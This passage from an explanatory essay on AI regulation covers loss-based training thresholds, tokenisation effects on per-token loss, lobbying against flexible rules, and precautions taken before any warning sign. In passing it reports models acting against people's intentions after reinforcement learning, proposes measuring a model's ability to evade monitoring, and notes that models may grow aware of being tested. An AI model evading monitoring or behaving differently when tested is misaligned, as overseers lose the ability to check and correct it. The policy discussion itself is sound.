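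Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

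The problem Davidmanheim raises is easier to fix. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide a word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. A total loss of 1.4 on a word is 0.7 per token if the word is split into two tokens, but only 0.35 if it is split into four. Anthropic's models would therefore reach a per-token limit sooner, even if they predicted the text equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

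The most serious objection is about reinforcement learning, which produces a large gain in ability that loss can't measure. Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but his figures are about OpenAI's models, and Pachocki had himself proposed using perplexity together with other measurements. The two companies now mostly disagree about which measurements to add and how much weight to give each.

### Are flexible rules too easy to weaken?

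A rule that officials can easily change is also easier for a company to lobby against. McCray and colleagues speculate that campaign groups may dislike regular reviews because large firms can better afford to lobby on the same issue every few years. NHTSA has relaxed its crash-reporting order twice, and the NIH narrowed its criteria for reviewing gene therapy trials until almost none qualified. When developers are racing each other, each can also argue for a looser limit by pointing to its rivals.

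Rigid rules have not done much better. The NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA and the 1976 chemicals law both stayed in force long after they were out of date. The EPA's air reviews tightened some limits and relaxed others, which suggests that flexibility need not favour only industry. The main protection was probably that outside scientists assessed the evidence before officials decided. A government could apply this to AI by requiring the same published evidence to loosen a threshold as to tighten it, and by not letting developers assess that evidence themselves.

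The objection that a hazard may arrive without any measurable warning is harder to answer. Pachocki admits that the next important abilities may be ones nobody is testing for, and expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested. In the invented example, if the monitors miss the hazard completely, the total loss with the trigger is 1 + 50 = 51 at the higher probability, slightly worse than doing nothing.

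For hazards like that, governments have to take some precautions before any alarm, as the biologists did when they chose weakened bacteria without knowing whether ordinary ones were dangerous. How much to spend on these precautions depends on how likely the hazard seems, so regulators need forecasts, but not precise ones. In the example with the slow response, acting at once is the cheapest policy whenever the probability is above about 13 per cent, so a government could choose it knowing only that the probability was between 20 and 80 per cent.
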